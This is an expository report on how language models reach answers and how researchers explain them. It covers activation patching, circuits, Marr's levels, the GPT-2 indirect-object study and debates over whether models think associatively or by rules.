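# Levels and vocabulary in explanations of how language models reach answers

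## What is being explained, and in which words?

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. A chat assistant produces its answers by repeating this computation, adding one token to the text each time. Nobody writes the steps by hand. Instead, training adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions improve, so an engineer can inspect every multiplication in the resulting program and still not know how it arrives at an answer. Researchers who try to explain this use several vocabularies. Some say that a model remembered its answer or followed a rule, others that a few dozen of its parts produced it, and it is often unclear whether two such statements disagree.

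### From prompt to next token

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer works on numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and gives each an identifying number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up each token's vector, a long list of numbers, in a table.

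These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, present the process as a running sum. Every position in the text has its own vector, the *residual stream*, and each layer changes that vector only by adding to it. The first additions in a layer come from *attention heads*, which carry information between positions. At position i, a head computes

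Σ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W, summed over every position j up to and including i.

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, W is a matrix belonging to the head, and aᵢⱼ is a weight the head computes by comparing the vectors at i and j. The weights determine where the head gets information, and W determines what it passes on. Keller and Eisenmann use the example of the word "bat", whose vector may at first contain traces of both the sport and animal meanings. If "baseball" appears earlier in the text, attention can remove the animal part.

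The second addition comes from a *feedforward block*, or MLP, which works within a single position and consists of *neurons*. Each neuron compares the incoming vector with a pattern fixed in training, and a nonlinear function turns the result into one number. The block multiplies each neuron's output vector by that neuron's number and adds the results to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues mention a well-known comparison of this arithmetic to a memory in which keys retrieve values. The comparison is apt, but it applies to every prompt, so it cannot show that any particular answer came from memory.

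After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score, or *logit*, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Since heads and feedforward blocks add their outputs to that vector, a token's logit is a sum with a term for each of them. Researchers can therefore compute how much a given head contributed directly to the logit of "95". That term leaves out any indirect effect the head had by changing the input to later layers.

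*Parameters* are the numbers in the model's matrices and tables. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt. *Activations* are the vectors and neuron values that the model computes afresh for each prompt. A *component* is any part of the network that a researcher chooses to explain, such as a head, a neuron or a whole feedforward block.

### Features and circuits

Single neurons are awkward units of explanation because most respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot reserve a neuron for each. Many researchers therefore work with *features*, which are directions or patterns in the activations that they interpret as representing concepts.

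Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" sometimes refers to a thing inside the model and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the *vehicle* of a representation and the second its *content*. Ferrando and colleagues define features as human-interpretable properties of the input, while *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines them as directions in activation space. Defining features as directions is better for questions about mechanism, since an experimenter can overwrite a direction inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues concede that the notion is still loose. They obtained their features by training a second, more readable network, with 30 million features, to imitate the neurons of Anthropic's Claude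 3.5 Haiku. They treat what they find in the second network as hypotheses about the original model, which they test by intervening in the original.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *circuit* as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. The components are usually heads and feedforward blocks, and a connection means that one component takes in what another has added to the residual stream. *Faithfulness* measures how closely the circuit, or any other proposed explanation, reproduces what the whole model does. Makou and colleagues deliberately make their definition of a circuit depend on method, so researchers who draw the graph or score faithfulness differently will find a different circuit for the same behaviour.

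### Ablation and activation patching

To find out what a component does, researchers change its activations while the model runs and watch the output. The crudest such intervention is *ablation*, which overwrites an activation with zeros or with its average over many prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why the result can be hard to interpret. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in", its activations reflect that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation may disturb any of these and make the output worse, so a worse output doesn't show which one was disturbed.

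*Activation patching* is more selective, because the replacement comes from another prompt that differs in one respect. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) contains a small example. The source prompt reads "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", with the last word missing. The destination prompt is identical except that "actor" replaces "linguist". Left alone, the model should complete the second prompt with "actor". The procedure goes as follows:

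1. Run the source prompt and save one activation, for instance the vector at the word "linguist" after a chosen layer.
2. Run the destination prompt as far as the same layer, and overwrite the vector at "actor" with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and see whether the answer moves from "actor" towards "linguist".

If patching one vector from one prompt's run into the other's changes the answer to match, that vector held what the model needed to name the subject. Repeating the test across layers and positions maps where the information is at each depth, but doesn't show what operation moved it. In experiments on models including OLMo-2-13B, the patch worked at the subject in early layers and at the last token in late ones. The map also omits everything the two prompts share. For example, the parts that handle the passive construction do the same work in both runs, so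 swapping their activations changes nothing.

The direction of the swap also matters. *Denoising* copies an activation from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not, and tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. *Noising* does the reverse and tests whether the activation is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two tests can give different results. Suppose component C fires only if A and B both do. Restoring A alone does not help because B is still wrong, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough, and corrupting either one alone does no harm. Real models contain something like the second case. When an experimenter disables certain heads, backup heads take over part of their work, about 70 percent in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. Disabling a head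 can therefore have little effect even if the head matters a good deal in normal operation.

For these reasons, Heimersheim and Nanda apply a patching result only to the kinds of prompt it came from. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) adopts the same caution and treats such results as evidence that an activation contributes causally under a given set-up, but not as an account of the algorithm.

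### Three descriptions of "36+59="

Lindsey and colleagues used the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. If some model completes this prompt with "95", three people might explain the answer as follows, leaving aside for now what experiments on arithmetic have found.

- "It carried the one."
- "Forty heads and neurons are enough to produce it."
- "It adds."

The last sentence describes the problem the model solves, which is to match each input with the right output. We can use it to predict the model's answers to new inputs, such as 132 for 47+85 and 83 for 31+52, but not what happens when part of the model is disabled. A network that had stored all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would add correctly within that range, and so would one that worked digit by digit, but disabling part of each would cause quite different errors.

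"It carried the one" describes a procedure. If the model follows that procedure, it should add a pair of numbers that never occurred together in training as accurately as a common pair. Disabling whatever passes the one from the units to the tens should make 36+59 come out as 85, while 31+52, which needs no carrying, should still come out as 83. If the model instead *recalled* the answer as a single stored fact, its accuracy should depend on how often each sum appeared in the training text. Damage could then destroy its answer to 36+59 and spare its answer to 36+58, provided the network does not store neighbouring sums in the same neurons.

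Almost all the predictions that follow from the sentence about forty components concern damage to the model. If we overwrite every other head and neuron with activations from unrelated sums, the model should still answer "95". We would have to test separately whether the same forty components handle 47+85. Removing one of the forty may not spoil the answer either, because the set can be sufficient without every component in it being necessary, and a backup may exist outside the set.

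All three sentences could be true of one model, which might add by carrying and use forty components to do it. Anyone who objects that "it isn't really carrying, it's just forty heads and neurons" is therefore treating answers to different questions as if they conflicted. The cognitive scientist David Marr similarly distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that execute the procedure. Two explanations compete when they give different answers to the same question. For example, "it carried the one" competes with "it recalled the sum", and "these forty components are enough" competes with "these forty are not enough".

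Recall and rule-following are not always rival explanations, because recall may be a step within a rule-like procedure. A child who adds by carrying the one, for example, also recalls that six and nine make fifteen. "It recalled" is a definite claim only once the speaker says whether the model recalled the whole sum or only part of it.

The descriptions also depend partly on one another. A model that gets 47+85 wrong does not add in general, and its error counts against the claim that it reliably carries. Williams and colleagues stress that well-chosen edge cases and patterns of failure can rule out algorithms before anyone examines the model's internals. Success is less informative, because many algorithms give the same correct answers.

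### What is simple: the model, the process or the explanation?

People who prefer one of these descriptions often do so because it is "simpler". The adjective can apply to three different things.

The processes inside a trained model may be complicated even though the transformer's design can be set out in a few equations and its basic training objective, to predict the next token, fits in one sentence. Lindsey and colleagues compare this with biology, where the basic principles of evolution are straightforward but the resulting organisms are intricate. Keller and Eisenmann likewise reject the argument that a system with such a simple objective can only repeat memorised patterns. The objective determines which outputs training rewards, but not how the network produces them.

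Retrieving a stored sum is a simpler process than carrying because it takes one step instead of several, but it needs a longer explanation if readers are to predict the model's answers. A person can write down the carrying procedure in a few lines, plus a table of the 100 one-digit sums, and use it to work out what the model will answer for any pair of numbers. "It has a table" is shorter, but nobody could use it to predict which sums the model will get wrong. An explanation that made this possible would have to list up to 10,000 entries.

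Philosophers of science have met the same difficulty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* distinguishes the simplicity of nature as a theory describes it from the simplicity of the theory's explanation, which might, for instance, use fewer adjustable parameters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* makes a related distinction between elegance (the number and conciseness of a theory's principles) and parsimony (the number of kinds of thing it postulates). These measures can conflict. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two rival theories, each more parsimonious by one standard. One unifies two sets of observations with a single complicated process, and the other treats them separately but needs only simple processes.

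An explanation can also be simple because its makers left things out. Lindsey and colleagues prune their diagrams to the most important connections and group related features by hand, and they call the results subjective simplifications. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A simple diagram may be useful and accurate about what it includes, but it isn't evidence that the model's process is simple.

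### Which sense of "mechanistic"?

Much of the work on these questions is called *mechanistic interpretability*, but "mechanistic" has no settled meaning. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the word's history and distinguish four uses. The narrow technical sense covers research that discovers the causal mechanisms by which a network's intermediate representations link its input to its output. The broad technical sense covers any description of a model's internals, whether or not anyone has tested cause and effect. The narrow cultural sense covers work from a particular community of researchers, many of whom entered the field because they were concerned about the risks of AI. The broad cultural sense covers all research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

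Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that influenced an image classifier's output. The term first appeared publicly in a series of online articles that researchers at OpenAI began publishing in March 2020. When the new community turned to language models in 2021, other researchers had already been examining neurons, attention and internal representations for years, and the label soon separated social groups as much as technical approaches. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a popular 2022 guide that counted activation patching as mechanistic but did not count the paper it credited for the technique.

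From here on, this report uses "mechanistic" in its narrow technical sense, because only that sense gives a reader something to check. Williams and colleagues take the definition from the philosophy of science, where a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce a phenomenon. They add that no single level of description is privileged, so an account in terms of features can be as mechanistic as one in terms of neurons. Some researchers reserve the word for a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that this would exclude most of the early work in the field, and it is too strict for this report because a partial mechanism can be real. The definition from philosophy is demanding enough. A feature that activates whenever a sum ends in 5 does not meet it until an intervention shows that the feature affects the answer. A list of forty sufficient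 components also falls short, because it identifies the entities but not their activities.

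## At which level is a claim made?

"It adds", "it carried the one" and "forty heads and neurons are enough" answer three questions that David Marr separated in his 1982 book *Vision*. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, restate his levels for any machine that processes information:

- The *computational* level concerns the goal of the computation and why that goal is appropriate.
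- The *algorithmic* level concerns the procedure, including how the machine represents its input and output.
- The *implementation* level concerns the physical device that carries out the procedure.

An account at the computational level explains why a computation is worth doing but, despite the level's name, includes none of its steps. Mechanistic Validity, an unsigned website on standards of evidence for claims about circuits, gives Marr's example of early vision. The visual system detects edges, which are worth detecting because they coincide with object boundaries and with changes in depth and lighting. Each level narrows the options at the next but doesn't reduce them to one. For example, the procedure of carrying digits in addition can run on a chip or on paper.

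Keller and Eisenmann point out that language models differ from brains here because engineers already know the hardware, the matrix multiplications and the training objective. But engineers do not know the procedure that training produced.

Marr's levels sort questions by how abstract they are, but a researcher can't use them to judge whether an answer is complete. The philosopher Carl Craver addressed that problem in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). According to Mechanistic Validity's summary, he required an explanation to specify a mechanism's entities and activities and how they are ordered in space, time and cause. A list of the heart's chambers, valves and muscles gives only the entities. To explain how the heart pumps, a physiologist must add that the muscles contract and the valves open and close, and in what order. In 2011, Kaplan and Craver added that the variables in an explanatory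 model must correspond to identifiable parts or activities of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts or activities. A formula that predicted all of a language model's addition errors would be useful, but on this view it would not explain them until someone found its variables inside the network.

### The complete trace

Any answer a language model gives can be explained by a full record of the computation the network performs on that input, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the *straightforward explanation*. For "36+59=", the record would contain every multiplication and addition between the token numbers and the final probabilities. It is a formal proof that this network gives this output for this prompt. But a reader who checked all of it would still not know what the model does with 47+85, which has a separate trace.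 Holtzman and Tan (2025) similarly argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that the only truly faithful explanation of an answer is its full computational graph, and that everyone agrees this explanation is useless.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi attribute the problem to the trace's lack of compression. By contrast, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's movements, and anyone who has them can extend the table. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

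The trace also shows that an explanation can be perfectly faithful and still useless. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from *explanatory faithfulness*, which also requires the activations that the explanation predicts at each layer to closely match the model's own. The trace is faithful in the second sense because its activations match the model's exactly.

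Their definition of a mechanistic explanation has four conditions.

- *Model-level*: the explanation concerns the network that turns a prompt into probabilities, and leaves out the surrounding software that samples tokens, calls tools or combines several models.
- *Ontic*: the entities in the explanation are real. "The aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether.
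- *Causal-mechanistic*: the explanation follows the causes from beginning to end without unexplained gaps. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" cites a law. A causal-mechanistic explanation would describe atoms that vibrate more vigorously and so sit farther apart on average.
- *Falsifiable*: some possible observation would show that the explanation is wrong.

The straightforward explanation appears to meet all four conditions. It concerns the network alone, refers only to numbers the network computes, and skips no step. A single wrong product would refute it. The conditions therefore distinguish mechanistic explanations from other kinds but not good ones from bad, a task Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave to later work. The conditions also exclude explanations by purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood". An answer to Marr's question of why a goal is appropriate is such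 an explanation, so it cannot count as mechanistic by itself.

The search for procedures inside models assumes that people can understand something shorter than the trace. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the *principle of explanatory optimism*. Its strong form holds that if an intelligence contains implicit explanatory knowledge and falls within some "explanatory complexity class", humans can understand everything important for its behaviour. The weak form holds that they can understand most of it. Humans need not already share the model's concepts, but the principle requires that few of the concepts that matter to its behaviour be *alien*, meaning that no effort or translation could make them intelligible. The explanation's length should also grow more slowly than the number of parameters and should not depend on the number of inputs. A list of 10,000 stored sums would fail the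 second condition because it needs an entry for each input.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give no argument that the principle is true, and they leave the complexity class undefined. For now, the principle is a working assumption. A successful explanation of one behaviour supports it for that behaviour and perhaps for similar ones.

### Six claims about one circuit

The usual example of such a success is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences generated from 15 templates, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong name by 3.56 on average. Wang and colleagues concluded that a circuit of 26 heads performs most of the task.

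"We know how GPT-2 small finds the indirect object" could mean that we know which heads matter, how they are wired, what each one does, what their activations represent, what procedure they carry out, or what problem they solve. Mechanistic Validity orders such claims from weaker to stronger. Moving to a stronger claim requires *bridging evidence*, which is evidence that the weaker claim does not provide. The site is anonymous, so the scheme has no authority from its source, but Marr and Craver give sufficient grounds for it. Craver required an explanation to include activities and organisation, which a list of heads lacks, and in Marr's scheme, knowing the procedure does not settle which problem it solves.

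To show which heads matter, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the 26 with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names. This removes information about who is repeated but keeps the grammar. The 26 heads preserved 87 percent of the logit difference. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* misreads this figure as the damage caused by removing the circuit. The figure measures whether the 26 heads are sufficient, because the researchers kept them and removed the others.

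Necessity is harder to establish. When Wang and colleagues disabled the three heads that contribute most directly to the right answer, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because backup heads compensated. They also removed the same heads from the 26-head circuit and from the full model to see whether the effects were equal. They were roughly equal for random selections and for whole classes of heads, but an automated search for the worst case found selections for which the two effects differed by up to 3.09, almost the size of the original effect.

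No list of heads shows how they are connected. The bridging evidence came from *path patching*, a version of activation patching that changes what one component receives from another and leaves the other routes between heads alone:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three random names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original again with every head fixed at its original output, except for one sender, which gets its output from the random-name version.
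3. Record what a chosen receiver would take in under these conditions.
4. Run the original once more, change only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. Three *name mover heads* had the largest direct positive effect on the logits. Four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) affected the name movers' *queries*, the vectors that determine which earlier positions a head draws on. The S-inhibition heads depended on two *duplicate token heads* and two *induction heads*, all working at the second "John". Wang and colleagues tested the connection from duplicate token heads to S-inhibition heads by path patching, although *Case Study* describes it as an inference from the order of the layers.

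The diagram still has a gap, because a direct path between two heads can run through feedforward blocks, which the study did not analyse. Disabling the blocks one at a time did little harm, except for the first, but disabling all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task. An arrow from one head to another may therefore leave out a computation nobody has described, and the explanation is incomplete by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard.

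The wiring also doesn't show what a head does with its input, so this has to be tested for each head. The evidence is strongest for the name movers. Wang and colleagues suspected that these heads copy whichever name they give a large attention weight. They took the vector at a name, computed what the head would output if it attended only to that position, and checked whether the name was among the five tokens that this output favoured most. It was more than 95 percent of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20 percent for the average head.

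The other functions have weaker support. In sequences of random tokens, the duplicate token heads attended strongly to an earlier occurrence of the current token, as the hypothesis predicts. Wang and colleagues say they did not have time to check whether the heads then copy that occurrence's position. The induction heads show that a head's function in one setting may not carry over to another. Earlier research had found that such heads continue repeated patterns, helping to predict B after A, B and a second A. In this circuit, they instead help to indicate where "John" occurred before.

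To claim that activations *represent* something, researchers need to know what information they carry and whether the model uses it. The S-inhibition heads could tell the name movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the position where "John" first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these by taking the heads' outputs from altered sentences. With new names in the old positions, only the information about position stays correct. If "Mary" and the first "John" trade places, the name to avoid stays the same but its position is wrong. If Mary becomes the giver, both are wrong. Combining such changes gave these differences between the logits of the right and wrong names:

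| Information about the name | Correct position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Most of the effect comes from position. The sum 2.31·P + 0.99·T fits the six results with an average error of 7 percent of the original difference. P is 1 for the correct position and −1 for the reversed one, and T is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. When both kinds of information are reversed, the name movers copy "John", and the model's output favors the wrong name almost as strongly as it originally favored the right one.

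This last result matters because of a test for representation that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 and Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt. Under this test, an activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and an intervention can make the activation *mis*represent the property and so cause the model to make errors. A classifier that reads the position of "John" from the activations would establish only the first condition. The patching experiment provides evidence for all three, although Wang and colleagues could not fully explain how the network encodes position. They suspect it encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John", since lengthening the start of the sentence made no difference.

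A procedure includes representations and also specifies what happens to them and in what order. Wang and colleagues describe theirs as follows: find all the names so far, remove any that are repeated, and output the one that remains. The path patching supports this order and the 87 percent supports the procedure's sufficiency, but a procedure should also predict behaviour on new inputs. They therefore tried sentences in which both names occur twice. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and the model must complete "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model preferred "John" 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When a third "John" replaced the second "Mary", the error rate was only 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence did not cause the increase.

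The result confirms that repetition matters but shows that the three steps are incomplete. Taken literally, they would remove both names and leave no answer, yet the model still preferred "Mary" in about 77 percent of cases. The steps also omit position, which had the larger effect in the patching experiment. A better description would be that the model marks where the repeated name first occurred, steers the name movers away from that place and, less strongly, from that name, and copies the name they still attend to. This description covers only the original kind of sentence. In the new ones, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", and Wang and colleagues do not claim to understand the consequences.

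Three descriptions of the problem being solved all give "Mary" in the original templates: "name the indirect object", "name the person who is not the subject of the last clause" and "repeat the name that has occurred only once". Researchers can distinguish them only by testing sentences outside those templates. The model's errors on sentences with a second "Mary" suggest that it relies partly on the third rule, but its successes show that it does not rely on that rule alone. The model's success rate also depends on how researchers state the problem. In Wang and colleagues' test, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, whereas *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80 percent for the same model and task. Both figures could be correct, because the model might rank "Mary" above "John" and some other word above both.

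A computational account in Marr's sense would also have to explain why a program that predicts text should solve this problem, and whether the problem is separate from the wider one of tracking who is who. Disabling the 26 heads and testing the model on other tasks would help answer the second question, but *Case Study* lists that as untested. Wang and colleagues address the first question with a guess about two heads that *lower* the right name's logit. These heads might help the model hedge, which would reduce the penalty in training when it is wrong. None of their reported results on the circuit test this guess.

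### Procedures first or parts first?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi aim for the algorithmic level. They want an explanation precise enough to run as a program, with stages that researchers can locate in the model's layers. Early cognitive scientists had a similar preference and, according to Keller and Eisenmann, considered neuroscience premature while nobody knew which algorithms the neurons implemented. The indirect object study gives this preference some support. Wang and colleagues chose the task partly because it has an interpretable algorithm, and their knowledge of duplicate detection led them to try sentences with a second "Mary". They concede that someone could have thought of those sentences without knowing the circuit.

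Other researchers think that finding the right parts has to come first. Williams and colleagues discuss a 2025 survey of open problems by Lee Sharkey and colleagues, who describe the aim as "carving neural networks at their joints". Neurons and attention heads often don't match any clear function, and a procedure built from badly chosen parts may misdescribe what the network does. The induction heads are an example, since their familiar name would have suggested the wrong role. But good parts do not guarantee a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that low-level explanations may be hard or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones, and they compare this problem to the unsettled question of whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from particle physics.

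Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and mechanisms at one scale contain mechanisms at the next. A biologist describing a brain circuit can treat a neuron's firing as a simple activity, while one studying ion channels may try to explain the firing itself. Similarly, "copies a name" is one step in the account of GPT-2 small, but we can also ask how the head's matrices do the copying.

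Nesting of this kind makes Marr's three levels hard to apply to a trained network, though Williams and colleagues do not discuss Marr. Mechanistic Validity counts a list of attention heads as implementational. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "implementation" for the matrix multiplications and the hardware, and consider that level already known. Holtzman and Tan assign most research on model internals to the implementation level and experiments with prompts to the computational level, and expect the two to meet at the algorithmic level. One of their examples of a computational finding is that models do well on ciphers that shift each letter by 1, 3 or 13 places, which are common online, and much worse on other shifts. This pattern hints at why models acquired the skill. The study of indirect objects would be implementational in Holtzman and Tan's scheme but largely algorithmic in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's.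 Stating which question a result answers is therefore safer than relying on the name of a level.

For Williams and colleagues, the choice of level depends on what the researcher wants to do. They cite causal abstraction, a formal method of relating detailed and simplified descriptions of a network, as work in the same spirit. Their pluralism is about which question to ask, and an answer to that question can still be wrong. Someone who wants to stop GPT-2 small from completing these sentences correctly needs a list of heads, and a list that omits the backups will not be enough. To predict when the model will choose the wrong name, they would need to know how it handles repetition and position, and knowing which 26 heads are involved would hardly help.

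## What do "associative" and "rule-like" mean?

"It recalled the sum" and "it carried the one" describe different procedures for addition. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued over a similar contrast between thinking that works by association and thinking that follows rules. People now apply these terms to language models, often without noticing that "associative" has several meanings and that a model can be associative in one sense but not another.

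### Four claims in one word

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* separates four kinds of theory that share the name.

- *Learning*: an organism comes to link two things because of how they occurred in its experience. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a bell that had accompanied meat powder, and Thorndike's cats learned to lift a lever because this opened their box.
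- *Structure*: two mental states form an associative structure if activating one activates the other with no further state in between. Someone with the structure salt/pepper thinks of pepper on thinking of salt. Such a link makes no statement. Green/toucan means only that one idea brings up the other, whereas the thought that a toucan is green attributes a colour to a bird.
- *Transitions*: a train of thought is associative if it moves along such links regardless of logical form. Someone might go from "this coffee shop is cold" to "Russia should annex Idaho" because they associate Idaho with cold. By contrast, the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" works whatever P and Q are.
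- *Physical realisation*: the underlying machinery consists of nodes with connections of varying strength, as in an artificial neural network.

One of these claims can be true without the others. If a child's father makes dinner whenever he comes home, the child may come to associate his arrival with dinner, or may learn the statement "if Daddy is home, dinner will come soon". The same associative learning could produce either. A thinker can also repeat an inference so often that the premises bring the conclusion to mind by habit. And a network of weighted connections can implement a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer that manipulates symbols by rules. Knowing that a language model is a neural network therefore settles only the claim about physical realisation.

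To explain a particular answer, we need to know how the model got from input to output. An *associative process* does this through links that past co-occurrence or feedback has strengthened. A *rule-like process* applies the same operation to every input of a kind, including inputs never seen in training. A process can be both, because the first definition concerns where the links came from and the second concerns how widely an operation applies. If every connection weight counts as a link, then everything a trained network does is associative, and the term doesn't distinguish one process from another. The term is informative when the links join particular contents, such as "36+59" and "95".

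### What associative training can produce

In *The New Associationism* (draft, June 2026), Rothschild asks what the success of AI would imply about human learning if today's systems turned out to be good models of it. He argues for a modest associationism about learning, centered on error correction.

Associationists came to this idea because co-occurrence alone doesn't explain what animals learn. In 1969, Leon Kamin trained rats to expect a shock after a light and then added a sound that always came with the light. The rats did not learn that the sound predicted the shock. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained such results in 1972 with a model in which the strength V of each cue changes after a trial by

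ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV).

Here λ is the greatest associative strength the outcome can support, ΣV is the combined strength of the cues present, and α and β set the speed of learning. Once the light fully predicts the shock, ΣV equals λ, so the error (λ − ΣV) is zero and the sound gains no associative strength.

Language models are trained in a similar way. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, training pushes that token's logit up in proportion to 1 − p, and pushes every other token's logit down in proportion to the probability the model gave it. Backpropagation calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and training adjusts all of them slightly. Rothschild finds the same mechanism in image generators, which learn to predict the noise added to a picture, and in game-playing systems, which learn to predict how promising a position is. He concludes that AI supports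 the associationist ideals of a single learning mechanism for many domains and gradual improvement through the correction of errors. He also thinks AI has nearly refuted the old objection that such mechanisms are too weak for structured thought.

Two qualifications limit this vindication. First, engineers build a good deal of structure into a network before training. Image-recognition networks process every small area of a picture in the same way, and a transformer has attention heads. Each head uses the same matrix at every position in the text, whatever the token, so training does not have to create that uniformity. Second, the training process differs from the processes it leaves in the network, and Rothschild writes that what associationist training produces "is not itself associationist."

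His reason is that trained models' behavior looks much more like reasoning than like conditioning. That is evidence about outputs, and a large enough store of answers could produce some of the same outputs. But the distinction between training and the model it produces doesn't depend on this evidence. When a model gives too little probability to "95" after "36+59=", the same learning rule can reduce the error by strengthening a stored answer to that sum or by improving a part that handles carrying.

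Some critics would also dispute the word "vindication". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor and Randy Gallistel argue that adding mechanisms such as error correction to associationism effectively abandons the parsimony at its core. This dispute is partly about what counts as associationism, and settling it would not tell us how a trained model adds numbers.

### Do language models think by association?

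A more ambitious argument tries to reach a conclusion about transitions from the ways in which people can change a model's behaviour. It began as a reply to Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, who combine the idea that thinkers are by nature rational with the claim that ChatGPT, if it thinks, does not respond correctly to its evidence. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, restate the argument in this form:

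1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. Therefore, language models do not think.

An inference is correct here if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends with. A thinker counts as rational if most of its inferences are correct.

The case for premise 2 is that a language model's starting beliefs would be about statistical patterns among words, and so would not support conclusions about the world. But word statistics can be evidence about the world. Someone who knew only that most texts continue "the capital of France is" with "Paris" would have a fairly good reason to believe that Paris is the capital of France. The claim also assumes that a system trained to predict words can represent only words, but the training objective does not determine whether that is true.

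Gottlieb and colleagues argue against premise 1. They argue that being irrational means making incorrect inferences, which are still inferences. Since making inferences is a form of thinking, anything irrational thinks.

This shows that irrational thinkers are possible, but Stoljar and Zhang offer premise 1 as true by and large, not as a necessary truth. They say we would do better not to regard a system that never responds correctly to its evidence as a thinker at all. The teacher's student differs from such a system because a student who gets other problems right has already shown an ability to reason. Stoljar and Zhang's defence is also incomplete, because it covers only systems that are never right, whereas their premise also excludes a thinker that is wrong slightly more than half the time.

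Gottlieb and colleagues then consider a third possibility, that language models think in a way that is neither rational nor irrational. Their own argument runs:

1. If people can directly change a mental transition only by extinction or counterconditioning, and not by rational intervention, then it is probably associative.
2. People can directly change a language model's mental transitions only by extinction or counterconditioning.
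3. Therefore, if language models make mental transitions at all, these are probably associative.

*Extinction* weakens a link between two items by repeatedly presenting one without the other, such as ringing a bell without bringing food. *Counterconditioning* gives something an opposite value, for instance by shocking a dog whenever it tries to leave the yard. Premise 1 rests on the observation that associations are hard to change by argument. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk will feel sick at its smell, even after learning that the fish had been poisoned.

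To support premise 2, Gottlieb and colleagues review the ways of changing a model's behaviour. They imagine a model trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". If engineers continue its training on Wikipedia, where "furiously" rarely follows "sleep", the link between the two words fades, which they classify as extinction. When human raters give low scores to the reply "that's a stupid question" and the model stops producing it, they classify this as counterconditioning. Raising the temperature setting makes the choice of token more random. This changes the output without targeting any particular transition, so they do not count it as direct.

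They find chatting the hardest case. If a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can continue by pairing 4 with 9, and they grant that this looks like learning and not much like association. They reply that a model's weights stay fixed during a chat. A thinker can act on a reason only if the thinker believes it, and a model's beliefs, if it has any, are plausibly in its weights. If so, nothing a user types could become the model's own reason for an answer.

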